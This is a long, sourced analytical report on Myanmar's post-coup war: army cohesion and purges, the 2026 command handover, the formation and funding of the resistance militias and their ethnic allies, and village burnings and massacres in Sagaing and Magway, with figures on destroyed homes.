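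Senior leaders, most of them in Naypyitaw, felt safe until Lashio fell and the fighting moved into Mandalay Region. Min Aung Hlaing dealt with their discontent by reassigning or removing them. By USIP's count, he had reassigned more than 100 senior officers since the coup and removed or arrested 50. At least 15 senior commanders, two of them lieutenant generals, went to jail over their business dealings. Earlier rulers had also purged officers for corruption, but USIP considers the scale and harshness of these arrests unprecedented. The arrests served as a warning to other generals not to make money without his approval, and they shifted control of the army's patronage towards him and his family.

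The purges weakened the army militarily by replacing dozens of experienced commanders with men who had never led troops in combat. Selth sees a similar trade-off in the intelligence purges of 1983 and 2004, both of which led to notable intelligence failures.

Min Aung Hlaing had presided over some of the worst defeats in the army's history, but senior commanders did not try to oust him by force. According to *War by other means* (Michaels, 2026), an analysis for the International Institute for Strategic Studies, they feared that doing so would damage the army's cohesion and the authority of the commander-in-chief's post. Some of them saw the 2025–26 election as an orderly way to weaken his control, even if it made him president.

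### Belief, interest or no way out

Analysts disagree about which of these bonds mattered most. Koo stresses a common identity and the sharing of spoils. USIP treats ideology as only moderately important, puts more weight on the army's structure and patronage, and finds that the generals increasingly had to rely on coercion. The period after 2023, when rewards shrank and defeats mounted, provides a rough test of these explanations.

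Commanders did not defect in large numbers even when there was less money to be made in the army, which is a problem for the view that money kept them loyal. The economy was contracting, Min Aung Hlaing was taking control of his commanders' businesses, and by 2022 soldiers had already missed their yearly payout from the army's conglomerate. One possible explanation is that life outside the army had become worse too. An officer could still keep relatives out of conscription and obtain scarce goods, and some could still make money. In September 2026 the deputy commander-in-chief was urging battalion and brigade officers to avoid misconduct, but former soldiers said the reality was very different, according to Burma News International's *Junta Deputy Commander Calls for Integrity, but Reality Tells a Different Story*. The argument that officers still benefited from staying is plausible but hard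 to disprove, since almost any officer can be said to have something left to lose.

Officers' belief in the army's official mission seems to have weakened without causing the army to split. USIP reports that the army had burned 101,463 civilian homes, mostly in the Bamar heartland it claimed to protect, and that many officers no longer saw its stated causes as its real purpose. But an officer could stop believing that the army protected Buddhism and still believe that it must never split. Michaels describes the generals as reluctant to move against Min Aung Hlaing, which suggests that the belief in unity survived at the top.

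The lack of a safe way to desert is the explanation that best fits the behaviour of the lower ranks. Thousands of soldiers who had not deserted surrendered when the resistance surrounded them. Surrendering with their whole unit meant they did not have to plot, travel or trust a stranger on Telegram. But beaten troops surrender in most wars, including troops who would rather have kept fighting, so the surrenders do not prove that these men had been waiting for a chance to leave. The lack of a safe way out also does not explain why the generals in Naypyitaw stayed. They were in much less physical danger and had the most to gain from the army's survival, so self-interest and loyalty to the institution probably mattered more to them than fear.

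### Forecasts of collapse

In 2021 a senior NUG figure claimed that up to 3 per cent of the army had already left, and that losing another 0.4 per cent would set off a domino effect and bring it down. Asialink reported the claim and saw no grounds for it. It equated 3 per cent with up to 10,000 people, which puts the supposed threshold at a little over 11,000. USIP's estimates of defections and desertions up to the second half of 2024 add up to 20,800, but the army did not collapse, because soldiers mostly left one at a time and the army kept recruiting.

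CFR was more confident of collapse in early 2024. Its article relied heavily on a Washington Post report based on interviews with more than thirty soldiers who had surrendered or defected. It also cited a count of more than 5,500 troops killed or captured since October 2023, including ten brigadier generals. The soldiers' accounts of hunger and torture may well have been accurate, but they came from units that had broken and could not show how the others were holding up. CFR also expected conscription to backfire by driving young people into the resistance or abroad. Many did flee, but the draft also gave the army tens of thousands of new men.

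USIP was more careful after the fall of Lashio. It thought collapse unlikely in the near term, but expected the army to keep losing ground until key commanders changed their minds about the regime. Instead, the army recovered with the help of conscripts, more air power and Chinese pressure on some of its enemies. By April 2026, Michaels found its position steadily improving while its opponents grew more tired and divided. Nobody can know whether the commanders would have turned against the regime if the defeats had gone on for another year or two.

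### A new commander-in-chief

On 30 March 2026 Min Aung Hlaing gave up command of the armed forces, which he had held since 2011, to become president. His successor, General Ye Win Oo, had led the troops who arrested Aung San Suu Kyi on the morning of the coup, and had run military intelligence since 2020. Six people, including diplomats, analysts and a defector, said Ye Win Oo owed the job mainly to his closeness and loyalty to Min Aung Hlaing, according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times, *Myanmar's former spymaster Ye Win Oo rises to become military chief*.

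The new commander-in-chief was an unusual choice. No intelligence chief had ever led the armed forces. He had trained at the Officer Training School rather than the more prestigious Defence Services Academy, and had little experience of combat command. Less than two weeks before the handover, the Myanmar think tank ISP-Myanmar, in its *Naypyitawlogy Outlook* (2026), considered the long-serving deputy commander, Soe Win, more likely to get the post. Michaels cites several sources who said that Soe Win refused it and insisted on retiring. That suited Min Aung Hlaing, because Soe Win had enough standing in the army to act on his own.

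Soe Win instead became chairman of a new Union Consultative Council. In February, experts expected this council to let Min Aung Hlaing become president without loosening his grip on the army, according to Reuters' *Myanmar junta plans 'super-body' to tighten grip on military, new government* (2026). DVB's *Myanmar's Union Consultative Council formed; National Defence and Security Council reformed* (2026) cites a source close to the regime who by April was calling the chairmanship a consolation prize without real power. If the source is right, the president's control of the army depends mostly on Ye Win Oo's personal loyalty.

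The handover formally creates a second centre of power. Under the constitution, the commander-in-chief, not the president, heads all the armed forces. Ye Win Oo, his deputy and the three security ministers he is entitled to choose hold five of the eleven seats on the National Defence and Security Council, whose consent the president needs to declare a state of emergency. Captain Zin Yaw told DMG, a news agency from Rakhine State, that Ye Win Oo would run military operations but have no political power, much like Min Aung Hlaing under Suu Kyi's government. But Min Aung Hlaing staged his coup from that post, so Ye Win Oo could still pose a threat to the president.

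Through late 2026 there was little sign of a rift. In August AFP still described Ye Win Oo as a staunch loyalist, in The Straits Times' *Thai, Myanmar military chiefs meet as post-coup thaw progresses*. In October President Min Aung Hlaing replaced the defence minister with Yar Pyae, who had held senior security posts under him since the coup. The constitution gives that choice to the commander-in-chief, but DVB's *Min Aung Hlaing appoints Yar Pyae as new Defence Minister* (2026) credits it to Min Aung Hlaing alone. Transfers within the army also continued. Lieutenant General Than Htike became joint chief of staff in October, DVB reported, and the Naypyitaw regional command got a new commander in November. That month Ye Win Oo also appointed a new judge advocate general, the army's chief lawyer, according to a Burmese-language report by DVB (2026). He makes some senior appointments, but it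 is unclear how freely.

He is weak inside the army, so for now he depends on the president. CGS's *Loyal Puppet*, a reprint of an Irrawaddy analysis, notes that he has no power base of his own but warns that the post could still go to his head. His promotion disappointed commanders who had hoped for a change, and ISP-Myanmar reads it as a signal to younger generals that the top job is out of reach for at least five years. The deputy, Kyaw Swar Lin, is one of those younger generals, and older officers had reportedly complained that he was arrogant.

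Michaels points out that Min Aung Hlaing himself became commander in 2011 partly because he looked weak and easy to manage. He doubts that Ye Win Oo will follow every instruction under serious pressure. A Myanmar analyst in contact with military officials told Reuters that the new commander would comply with the president "for at least two years", which would be until spring 2028.

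## How new militias and old ethnic armies became allies

No army unit defected to the protesters with its officers and weapons, so the protesters had to build an armed force out of civilians. Ethnic armies that had fought the state for decades gave them refuge, much of their training and some of their guns. By late 2022 the new forces had tens of thousands of members, and a year later one of these forces was fighting inside a state capital.

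### From protest guards to the People's Defence Forces

The first armed groups grew out of the protests. According to The Diplomat's *The Emergence of Civilian Resistance to Military Rule in Myanmar* (2022), demonstrators formed guard units with rudimentary weapons, and night watchmen warned their neighbours when the security forces were coming. On 14 March 2021 the committee of ousted legislators announced that civilians had a right to defend themselves. Young people who had trained with ethnic armies taught others what they had learned. When the NUG founded the People's Defence Forces (PDFs) on 5 May, many local groups already existed, and many more formed soon after.

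On 7 September 2021 the NUG's acting president, Duwa Lashi La, declared a "people's defensive war" and called on citizens everywhere to revolt. A regime spokesman dismissed this as a bid for attention before the UN decided who should represent Myanmar, though he admitted that attacks had increased. The NUG claimed 170 clashes and more than 250 bombings in the first month. But *Seizing the State* (Ye Myo Hein and Myers, 2021) found that local commanders had organised the attacks without the NUG coordinating them beforehand.

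The two analysts call the war defensive only in a moral sense, since the resistance aimed to overthrow the army and take over the state. The ethnic armies had mostly fought to hold their own territory. Students who fled the crackdown of 1988 had also wanted to take power, but their army, the All Burma Students' Democratic Front, became one more rural insurgency. By contrast, many of the new groups fought in the Bamar lowlands, where Bamar-led armed groups had not tried to take control for almost 50 years, according to Crisis Group's *Crowdfunding a War* (2022).

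People often call all of these groups PDFs, but USIP's *Understanding People's Defense Forces Myanmar* (2022) distinguishes three types:

- PDF battalions are larger units that the NUG formed or recognised. They can operate across several townships, mostly under commands that the NUG shares with ethnic armies.
- Local defence forces are independent township militias, often led by activists, with anything from a dozen to a few thousand members. They raise their own money and fight with landmines, sabotage and targeted killings.
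- People's defence teams are units that the NUG set up in villages and towns to train recruits, carry supplies and fight as urban guerrillas. The NUG said it had them in 250 of the country's 330 townships.

Groups could change type, and by late 2022 about 100 local defence forces had become PDFs. In 2021 Ye Myo Hein and Myers estimated that the NUG commanded 30 per cent of the groups and had some links with another 40 per cent, while the remaining 30 per cent acted independently.

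Analysts put the total strength of the PDFs and local defence forces at around 25,000 in November 2021. Sources close to the groups and the NUG said there were more than 500 of them, but the analysts could list only 309 that had issued statements or given interviews. Some groups existed only on paper. A year later Ye Myo Hein, writing for USIP, used interviews to estimate that the PDFs alone had about 65,000 troops, and cited another estimate of at least 30,000 people in the local defence forces.

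He also reported around 300 PDF battalions of 200 to 500 troops each. That would be 60,000 to 150,000 troops, so if the total was 65,000, most battalions were near the minimum size. The resistance clearly grew quickly, but these estimates depend heavily on people in or close to it, and nobody has made an independent count.

### The early allies and the armies that held back

Crisis Group names four main ethnic organisations that gave the new forces material support: the Chin National Front, the Karenni National Progressive Party, the Kachin Independence Organisation and the Karen National Union. The Karen union sheltered the NUG in its territory. The regime accused the union of breaching its ceasefire by training anti-coup groups, which the union denied, according to Burma News International's *KNU Denies Military's Accusation of Training Anti-Coup Groups*. But Fulcrum's *Ethnic Armed Organisations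 in Post-Coup Myanmar* includes an AFP photograph from May 2021 of an activist doing basic military training at one of the union's camps.

The Kachin army trained and equipped a PDF for its region and took command of it. In October 2021 the NUG announced a joint command with the Kachin, Karenni and Chin organisations and the students' army formed in 1988. The Karen union instead agreed a separate joint command with the NUG for its own area. Ethnic armies also gave the new forces access to the borders, where they could buy weapons on the black markets of Thailand, China and Laos.

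In return, the ethnic armies gained recruits, because they commanded many of the PDFs in their areas. They also gained weapons customers and some money from NUG bonds earmarked for minority regions. The war in the centre also helped them, since troops fighting in Sagaing could not attack the Kachin or the Karen. In one early campaign, Chin and Sagaing groups tried to open a corridor between Kachin and Arakan Army territory. Ye Myo Hein and Myers thought this campaign served the ethnic armies' interests better than the NUG's.

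The alliance also had a political basis. The minorities had long wanted a federal union in which their states would govern themselves, and the NUG promised them one. But the NUG's leaders came largely from the party whose government the ethnic armies had been fighting before the coup. When the NUG founded the PDFs, Radio Free Asia reported that some of those armies did not trust it. PeaceRep's *Financing the Anti-Military Resistance* (2024) cites a survey that found broad support for the NUG, including among minorities whose armies were not allied with it. According to the same survey, many people still saw the NUG as a Bamar body. The Karen union's foreign affairs chief gave a simpler reason for his support, telling Radio Free Asia that the two sides were discussing "fighting a common enemy".

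The Arakan Army avoided committing to either side, according to T.wai's *Rebel politics after the coup*. It already had a truce with the regime and was building its own administration in Rakhine State. Ye Myo Hein and Myers expected it to defend its territory but not to fight beyond it.

The armies of the Northern Alliance supported nearby PDFs when they had a local interest in weakening the Tatmadaw. The alliance included the Kachin, Ta'ang and Arakan armies and the Kokang-based Myanmar National Democratic Alliance Army, which was fighting the regime in northern Shan State in 2021. But the Kokang, Ta'ang and Arakan armies did not join the NUG's joint command, so they could make peace without consulting it. The United Wa State Army kept its ceasefire and stayed out of the fighting.

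PDFs also varied in how much they depended on an ethnic army. The Centre on Armed Groups' *Towards a deeper understanding of Myanmar's People's Defence Forces* describes the Mandalay PDF as an autonomous force with important allies, and the Karenni Nationalities Defence Force as deeply tied to an ethnic army. Many local groups in the dry zone were far from any ethnic army and had much less help.

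### How the Karenni built an army

The Karenni of Kayah State were among the quickest to turn a protest movement into an army. In March 2021, after the shootings began, some young Karenni protesters trained with the Karenni Army, the small armed wing of the Karenni National Progressive Party, according to ISP-Myanmar's *Karenni Nationalities Defense Force (KNDF)* (2025). The party later said that soldiers had arrested youths returning from its training and had attacked the party's forces on 20 May, as reported in Burma News International's *Fighting Breaks Out Between KNPP and Tatmadaw in Karenni State*.

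On the same day, soldiers entered the town of Demoso, opened fire in residential areas and arrested 13 people. Myanmar Now's *Karenni resistance fighters open new front against junta* reports that on 21 May a new group, the Karenni People's Defence Force, seized and burned three outposts with help from a local ethnic army, and three police officers died. Two days later its fighters surrounded the police station at Moebye, just across the border in Shan State, and told the soldiers and police inside to surrender. When they refused, the fighters attacked with handmade guns.

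The attackers had also planned how to block reinforcements. Felled trees stopped three army trucks coming from the north, and an ambush delayed six more from Loikaw, the state capital. An infantry battalion a mile away only fired from a distance. The station fell after three hours. A fighter who took part estimated that 15 to 20 of about 30 soldiers and police had died, along with one fighter on his own side. The regime admitted in its newspaper that some of its men had died and others were missing. The attackers burned the buildings and scattered before the reinforcements arrived. A similar attack on the Demoso police station that afternoon failed when the army arrived with armoured vehicles.

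The scattered groups merged on 31 May to form the Karenni Nationalities Defence Force. In *Interview with Karenni Nationalities Defense Force (KNDF)* (2021), one of its officials told Myanmar Peace Monitor that young people had little chance of success if they kept fighting separately. The force told Burma News International in another early interview that it represented 70 or 80 per cent of the state and followed the party's political line. Its biggest problem was a shortage of weapons and ammunition. The merger gave the force an experienced leader, Major General Aung Myat, who also commands the Karenni Army.

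Civilians suffered heavily as a result of these first attacks. In June, 300 soldiers went from village to village around Demoso, firing at anything that moved, according to Free Burma Rangers' *Burma Army Attacks Drive Over 55,000 Karenni Into Hiding* (2021). The aid group said more than 50,000 people were in hiding, while the Karenni party put the number at 100,000.

The force nevertheless kept growing. ISP-Myanmar lists 27 battalions and estimates that the force had over 10,000 members in 2025. In June 2023, the force and other Karenni groups captured Mese, a town on the Thai border. A pro-army militia in the state defected to the resistance that year.

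On 11 November 2023, two weeks after the northern armies began their own offensive, Karenni forces launched Operation 1111. Three units attacked at the same time around Loikaw, Demoso and Moebye, and the Karenni claimed to have captured seven army positions, according to India Today NE's *Seven Myanmar Junta bases seized by Karenni armed group*. In Loikaw, they attacked the prison to free the people inside, and the university, which troops used as a base to raid and shell nearby villages. The army responded with air strikes and artillery that killed 20 civilians, according to a Karenni rights group cited in Radio Free Asia's *Myanmar's Karenni army attempts capture of Kayah capital*.

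In under three years, Karenni activists with handmade guns had become an army that could take most of a city. They captured Demoso and most of Loikaw, the state capital, but could not hold Loikaw against aircraft and artillery, and an army counteroffensive drove them out. The Irrawaddy's *Myanmar Junta Claims Capture of Demoso From Karenni Forces* reports that they gave up Moebye in July 2025 after eight months of bombardment, and that the regime claimed to have captured Demoso the following month.

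### Money and guns

No foreign government armed the resistance. The United States froze $1.1 billion of Myanmar's assets after the coup but did not give the money to the opposition or let the opposition borrow against it, Abuza writes in *Sustaining Funding for Myanmar's Spring Revolution*. The resistance had to rely mainly on donations, especially from Myanmar people living abroad. One donor in Australia told Crisis Group that he sent part of his income every month to an armed group in Magway and whatever he had left to another in Kayah State.

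A mobile game called War of Heroes raised almost $200,000 for the resistance, and an app raised more than $1 million from advertising. The NUG sold shares in Min Aung Hlaing's house in Yangon, ran a lottery and offered interest-free bonds repayable after two years. The first bond issue, in November 2021, was so popular that the NUG had to withdraw it within a day, Taipei Times reported. Buyers of the bonds and shares were in effect donating, since they did not really expect their money back.

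By June 2022 the NUG said it had raised $38 million from bonds and $7 million from the house, and its defence ministry reported $44 million in donations. Together these come to $89 million, about an eighth of the roughly $700 million it wanted for a single year. The defence ministry spent most of its money on weapons. Crisis Group estimated from published figures and the likely cost of arming fighters that the whole resistance might have raised hundreds of millions of dollars. A defence ministry official told USIP that the total was just over $55 million, but this probably left out much of the money people sent directly to armed groups.

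By 2022, donations from inside the country were falling because the regime was arresting and killing donors and many people had become too poor to give. An official of a Chinland Defence Force branch, one of the new Chin groups, told Crisis Group that the branch's donations had halved and that it had cut the number of soldiers in each battalion. Local people still fed the fighters. In parts of Sagaing and Magway, armed groups began collecting money from businesses, landowners and drivers, and it was often hard to tell a donation from a tax. In September 2022 the NUG's defence minister told PDFs not to collect taxes by force. McCartan's *Funding the People's Defence Forces in Myanmar* also lists taxes on natural resources among the groups' sources of income.

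Resistance groups bought weapons on the black market, where a second-hand AK-47 or M-16 cost at least 10 million kyat, or about $3,000. They also captured guns in raids and ambushes and got some from defectors, but neither method supplied enough. Prices were especially high in the centre, far from the border markets, so fighters there made their own guns. By April 2022 Ye Myo Hein had counted more than 70 workshops, which met about 30 per cent of local needs.

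USIP reported later that year that about 20 per cent of PDF troops had military-grade weapons and another 40 per cent had homemade ones. If there were 65,000 troops, that would be 13,000 and 26,000 respectively, leaving 26,000 with no weapons. Buying second-hand rifles for the 52,000 without military-grade weapons would have cost about $156 million, before ammunition.

Air defence was even harder to get. In early 2022 a campaign promoted by Pencilo, a Myanmar influencer in the United States, reportedly raised over $2 million for anti-aircraft weapons. In August the NUG announced that some were ready for use, but in November USIP found that most resistance troops still had no air defence, artillery or anti-armour weapons.

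### Did the ethnic armies make up for the missing defectors?

The ethnic armies brought far more fighters than the defectors did. In November 2021, when about 2,000 soldiers had defected, Ye Myo Hein and Myers estimated that the ethnic armies fighting the regime had 28,000 to 30,000 troops. The ethnic armies also had instructors and commanders who had fought the Tatmadaw for years with light weapons, as the new groups would have to, and territory where beginners could train in relative safety. A few hundred defectors could not have provided such territory, and even a defecting battalion would have needed somewhere to go.

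An alliance with the Kachin or the Karen did not take any battalions away from the regime. If an army unit had changed sides, the regime would have lost the unit and the resistance would have gained its weapons. Units stationed in Yangon, Mandalay or Naypyitaw could also have threatened the government where it was strongest, while most of the ethnic armies were in the hills and borderlands.

The ethnic armies also could not supply the heavy weapons that a defecting artillery unit or air base might have brought. Some had Chinese-made anti-aircraft weapons or artillery, but Ye Myo Hein and Myers thought these groups were unlikely to hand them over. The ethnic armies struggled against air power themselves. Mathieson reported that the Kachin army besieged the town of Bhamo in late 2024 and had still not taken it by early 2026, because the garrison had air strikes, artillery and supplies arriving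 by air and river.

Ethnic armies could also make peace without their PDF allies. The Mandalay PDF helped the Ta'ang army capture the ruby-mining town of Mogok, but had to leave when the Ta'ang accepted a truce brokered by China in late 2025, according to AFP. The Kokang army had also made a truce. Without these two allies, the PDFs in the area were short of expertise, weapons and ammunition by July 2026, according to *Myanmar's pro-democracy revolution weakens five years on* in The Straits Times. Michaels told AFP for that report that PDFs without ethnic allies would make truces, turn into local warlords or "be wiped out".

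The PDFs' decline after the truces is good evidence that they had depended heavily on the northern armies. But the regime was also gaining conscripts, drones and Chinese support, which makes the effect of the truces hard to isolate. The Karenni lost Moebye and Demoso even though their alliance held, so losing allies cannot explain all of the resistance's defeats.

Other alliances lasted too. In May 2026 the regime sent a column of reportedly more than 2,000 troops towards Hpapun, in Karen territory, and a Karen-led coalition was still fighting it on the road, according to Karen News' *Junta torches Kyaukkwin Village on Hpapun–Kamarmaung Road* (2026). In November the Kachin army captured an outpost in northern Shan State and cut a regime supply route from Mandalay, according to DVB's *KIA seizes regime outpost in northern Shan State* (2026).

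## Village war in Sagaing and Magway

Most of the new armed groups in the dry zone had no ethnic army close enough to shelter them, so they lived in their own villages and fought from there. The army responded by burning the villages. It had long recruited heavily in this region, and most of the people its soldiers killed there were Bamar Buddhists like themselves. Such killings therefore seemed more likely to break soldiers' loyalty in Sagaing and Magway than elsewhere, but the army did not split.

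### Why the army's recruiting ground rebelled

Families whose sons join the army for the pay and status are not necessarily loyal to the generals, and voters in the region favoured Suu Kyi's party. According to Crisis Group's *Resisting the Resistance* (2022), her party swept Sagaing in 2020 and even took Mingin, the only township there that the army's Union Solidarity and Development Party (USDP) had won in 2015.

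The army was also weak in the area. It had spent decades fighting in the hills, and here it lacked the bases, informers, supply lines and local knowledge it had there. This helps explain how the first armed groups survived, though the army's violence better explains why they formed. Crisis Group found that by May 2021, groups in Magway were arming more systematically in response to the army's atrocities and had begun to assassinate people they believed supported the regime.

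### The "four cuts"

The army fought the villages with the "four cuts", a doctrine from its wars against ethnic minorities that aims to deprive insurgents of money, food, intelligence and recruits. According to the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, the army adopted it in 1968 after studying how the British had worn down a communist insurgency in Malaya. The Karen were its first target. Karen Human Rights Group's *What is the Myanmar military's 'four cuts' strategy?* (2021) describes how soldiers fired on Karen villages, destroyed food and arrested people they suspected of helping the rebels.

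Local people in the dry zone fed and sheltered the resistance, so the army treated whole villages as the resistance's supply system. Soldiers burned food stores and seed banks and killed livestock, according to the UN human rights office's report *Situation of human rights in Myanmar* (2023). A UN factsheet records 282 incidents of burning nationwide in the first year after the coup and 1,355 in the second. By mid-2023 the conflict had displaced nearly 1.6 million people, over a million of them in Sagaing and Magway.

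### How a raid works

The columns in the best-documented raids had 80 to 150 men, sometimes including militiamen. They usually shell a village before entering it. In UN Geneva's *UN Human Rights Briefing Myanmar*, an official uses satellite images of a Bamar village to explain how ground troops moved in soon after the shelling stopped, stayed overnight, burned the village as they left in the morning and went on to the next one.

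Most villagers flee when they hear gunfire, and some are killed as they flee. In Budalin township in Sagaing, soldiers killed nine people fleeing after a clash by shooting them in the head, according to the UN. Those who stay behind are often too old or ill to leave. OHCHR found that more than 90 per cent of those who died in the burnings were over 60 or had a disability. On 25 March 2023, about 80 soldiers raided Sone Kone in Sagaing and burned 175 houses. Seven elderly residents died in the fires, including a paralysed woman and a blind woman.

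Soldiers loot the houses before they burn them. They also take prisoners, whom they may question, use as porters or kill. On 1 March 2023 about 100 soldiers entered Tar Taing, also in Sagaing, and held some 60 villagers in the monastery. They left the next day with ten men, three women and a child, and villagers found the bodies that evening. OHCHR considers the 99th Light Infantry Division probably responsible. *'Ogre' battalion uses brutality to instill terror in Myanmar* reports 16 dead and says the soldiers had taken them as human shields against landmines.

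Killings on this scale became more common. In the first year after the coup, most incidents that OHCHR documented involved two or three deaths. Between April 2022 and July 2023, it recorded about 22 mass killings (at least ten victims each), with an estimated 565 deaths. About 80 per cent of the deaths were in the central regions.

### The massacre at Mon Taing Pin

In May 2022 soldiers killed more than two dozen men in and around Mon Taing Pin, a village of about 400 houses in Ye-U township, Sagaing. An administration loyal to the NUG ran the village. *'They are going to kill us'* (Khin Maung Soe, 2022) contains a survivor's account, and photographs of the same events came from a soldier's phone.

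The shelling began at about six in the morning on 10 May. Some 150 soldiers and militiamen then entered the village from the west and killed two village guards. Hundreds of residents escaped on trucks and motorbikes, but there were too few vehicles for everyone, and many of the rest hid in the monastery. Soldiers stormed it at about nine and separated the men from the women. They tied the men up with their own shirts and with cattle ropes, took their cash and gold, and beat them while asking how many fighters and guns the village had.

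The next day the soldiers made ten of the younger men carry loot to the river and then killed them with machetes. In the afternoon they sat the other prisoners in pairs in front of a pagoda. A seated officer gave the order, and soldiers led the men away to be killed. Survivors later found burned bodies inside the houses. Eight prisoners lived, according to one villager because the local abbot and a senior monk in Naypyitaw had pleaded for them. The soldiers also released about 50 women and children.

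Myanmar Witness' *Mon Taing Pin and In Pin Massacre* (2023) checks this account against 143 images from the phone. One photograph, dated 10 May, shows at least 30 men with their hands tied. The investigators matched the building behind them to a rest house at the monastery. Photographs from 11 May show soldiers standing over at least five bodies, and two of the dead are among the prisoners in the earlier photograph. One soldier's tattoos, gold bangle and rings link him to both the bodies and a video, apparently from 13 May, in which three men compare how many people they have killed.

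The rifles have the number 708 on their butts, and Myanmar Witness concludes that the soldiers belonged to Light Infantry Battalion 708. The battalion is under Military Operations Command No. 4, based near Yangon. A source in Radio Free Asia's *Myanmar troops swap slaughter stories* agreed on the battalion but said another number on the guns referred to a company rather than a command.

Nobody has publicly explained who leaked the images or why, and Human Rights Watch's *Myanmar Military Atrocities Laid Bare in Gruesome Footage* (2022) says the organisation had not independently verified them. But the images closely match the survivor's account, including the cattle ropes. The photographs cannot establish the full death toll. Myanmar Witness gives 27, with 17 bodies in Mon Taing Pin and 10 in neighbouring In Pin, while villagers gave Khin Maung Soe 29 names.

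It is also unclear how high in the chain of command the order originated. An army defector thought officers would have needed permission to kill so many people, but there is no direct evidence against the battalion's commander. The regime's spokesman said the regime was investigating. A villager said that five of the dead belonged to the USDP, the army's own party, but the party could not confirm this. If he was right, supporting the party did not protect them from the soldiers. Troops later burned Mon Taing Pin again, including the homes of teachers who had joined the strikes, according to Radio Free Asia's *Myanmar troops torch Sagaing region village a second time*.

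### Counting the burned houses

The most widely used figures on burned houses come from Data for Myanmar, an independent group that adds up reports from national and local media. It checks many of them against NASA's fire data and leaves out cases without a clear date or number of houses, according to Narinjara's *2 years after military coup*. Later totals appeared in DMG (2024), Burma News International, Mizzima's *Nearly 120,000 civilian homes torched across Myanmar since 2021 coup* and *State repression increases under the Myanmar military's new leadership* (2026) by ACLED, which records conflict events worldwide.

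| Count up to | Homes burned nationwide | Of these in Sagaing | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2023 | 60,459 | 47,778 | Narinjara |
| March 2024 | 83,746 | not given | DMG |
| December 2024 | 112,485 | 75,864 | Burma News International |
| August 2025 | 119,411 | over 77,700 | Mizzima |
| Published by July 2026 | over 125,000 | not given | ACLED |

USIP's figure of 101,463, from 2024, is consistent with this series. Magway had lost 9,019 homes by February 2023, the second-highest total after Sagaing. The burning slowed in 2025. The count rose by fewer than 900 homes a month between January and August, down from about 3,200 a month over the last nine months of 2024.

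Myanmar Witness' *One year mapping fires in Myanmar* (2022) explains how investigators check a single fire. They first match photographs or video from social media to a place on the map, then try to narrow down the date using images from Sentinel-2, a European satellite that passes over every five days. At Hnaw Yoe, for example, images from 6 and 11 March 2022 showed the village before and after its destruction, and NASA's satellites detected heat there on 10 March.

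Each method can fail. Satellites can register heat from factories as a fire, and thick cloud can hide a real one. Sentinel's images are usually too coarse for counting burned houses, so someone has to count them on the ground or from a sharper picture. In April 2023 a column of about 100 soldiers allegedly burned eight villages in five days around Myinmu in Sagaing. Myanmar Witness' *Villages burn in Sagaing* could not verify the fires in two of the villages for lack of footage, heat data or usable images.

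These problems mostly make the totals too low, because Data for Myanmar leaves out cases it cannot confirm. However, a house that its owners rebuilt and soldiers burned again might be counted twice. The newest total may also lag behind events. A local committee reported more than 4,000 homes burned in just two townships of Mandalay Region in early 2026, according to Mizzima's *Over 100 killed and 4,000 homes destroyed in Myingyan District* (2026), but the national count that ACLED cites is only about 5,600 higher than the August 2025 count.

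Satellites also cannot show who lit a fire. Data for Myanmar attributes the burning of 115,568 of the 119,411 homes to the army and its allies. Nearly all of the rest were in Buthidaung, in Rakhine State, where the group has not identified who was responsible. The army denies burning homes and told OHCHR that "terrorist groups" had burned 923 houses in Sagaing and Magway between December 2021 and July 2023. Even if true, that would be less than 1 per cent of the total.

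### The Pyu Saw Htee

Some Bamar villagers sided with the army. People call their militias Pyu Saw Htee, after a legendary warrior king. The government had also used his name in 1955, for village militias meant to take over routine guard duties so that the army could fight.

The new militias grew out of local networks that had campaigned against Suu Kyi's party in 2020, according to Crisis Group. They included USDP members, army veterans and Buddhist nationalists, who feared that reform threatened their religion's place in society. In Magway, many of them marched in support of the coup in March 2021 and had formed militias by May. Others joined because they expected the resistance to kill them whatever they did. There are also many reports that the regime and its allies pressured people to join.

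Sources disagree on how far the army created the militias. Progressive Voice's *Pyu Saw Htee And Pro-Junta Thugs* (2024) argues that the army took the lead in setting them up. Crisis Group finds that they mostly organised themselves and that the army then put them to use. The regime has at times denied any part in forming them, but it also dropped leaflets in the dry zone boasting of the force it had organised. Progressive Voice and Crisis Group may differ partly because their accounts reflect different periods, since the army's support for the militias grew over time.

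Nationalist monks gave the militias religious backing, and some trained with them. Radio Free Asia's *Conflict between Myanmar's proxy forces may outlast a political resolution* includes a photograph of monks and militiamen at a firing range in Sagaing in February 2022. Myanmar Witness identified the monk Wa Tha Wa at a ceremony where villagers gave flowers to soldiers of Battalion 708. He was a senior monk in the nationalist movement Ma Ba Tha, and earlier reports had linked him to militia training. Footage of the ceremony appeared online the day before the raid on Mon Taing Pin.

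The army gave its new allies two-week training courses but few good weapons. Many got old flintlocks that the police had confiscated. Officers were often unsure who was on their side and worried about arming the enemy, and the resistance could easily capture guns from a weak militia. In early 2022 Sagaing's chief minister reportedly claimed that the authorities had raised 77 militias and given them some 2,000 weapons, about 26 per militia. The figures come from a regime official and cover only one region, so they are a poor guide to the size of the militia movement.

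The militias were useful mainly because the army had too few men to garrison the countryside. A column could burn several villages in a week, but the resistance could return once it left. Where most people supported the USDP, or where the army housed its veterans, a militia could keep a village on the regime's side between the army's visits. Militiamen also told the army who lived where, guided its columns and walked at the front, the most dangerous position. They also took part in atrocities. According to The Irrawaddy, militiamen in Sagaing's Kantbalu township killed a family of eight who supported Suu Kyi's party, including three children.

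In April 2022 Crisis Group judged that the strategy had largely failed. Most villages supported the resistance, which repeatedly attacked a village in Pale township that hosted militia training. The army was too stretched to protect its allies, and some militias handed over their guns. The Pyu Saw Htee could help the army hold scattered villages, but not whole townships. They did not disappear, though. BNI's *More than 20,000 homes and buildings torched nationwide during the coup* carries a June 2026 headline about killings by the militia in Pwintbyu, Magway.

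### Killings by the resistance

Resistance groups also killed civilians. A researcher told Crisis Group in January 2022 that since mid-2021 these groups had assassinated more than 1,000 people they believed to be pro-regime, mostly in and around the dry zone. Almost 200 were militia members or rumoured to be. The researcher also counted more than 220 suspected informers among those killed since the coup. Neighbours could support different parties before the coup, but afterwards anyone who disagreed with the prevailing view in their village had to conform, leave or risk being murdered.

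Revenge made the violence in the villages worse. In September 2021 resistance fighters in Taze township reportedly killed an alleged militia leader along with his wife, a son, a daughter and the daughter's five-year-old child. The next day another of his daughters and her husband, both police officers, reportedly led a raid on the village that burned down 15 houses belonging to members of Suu Kyi's party. Such killings gave frightened USDP families a reason to seek the army's protection, which made them targets.

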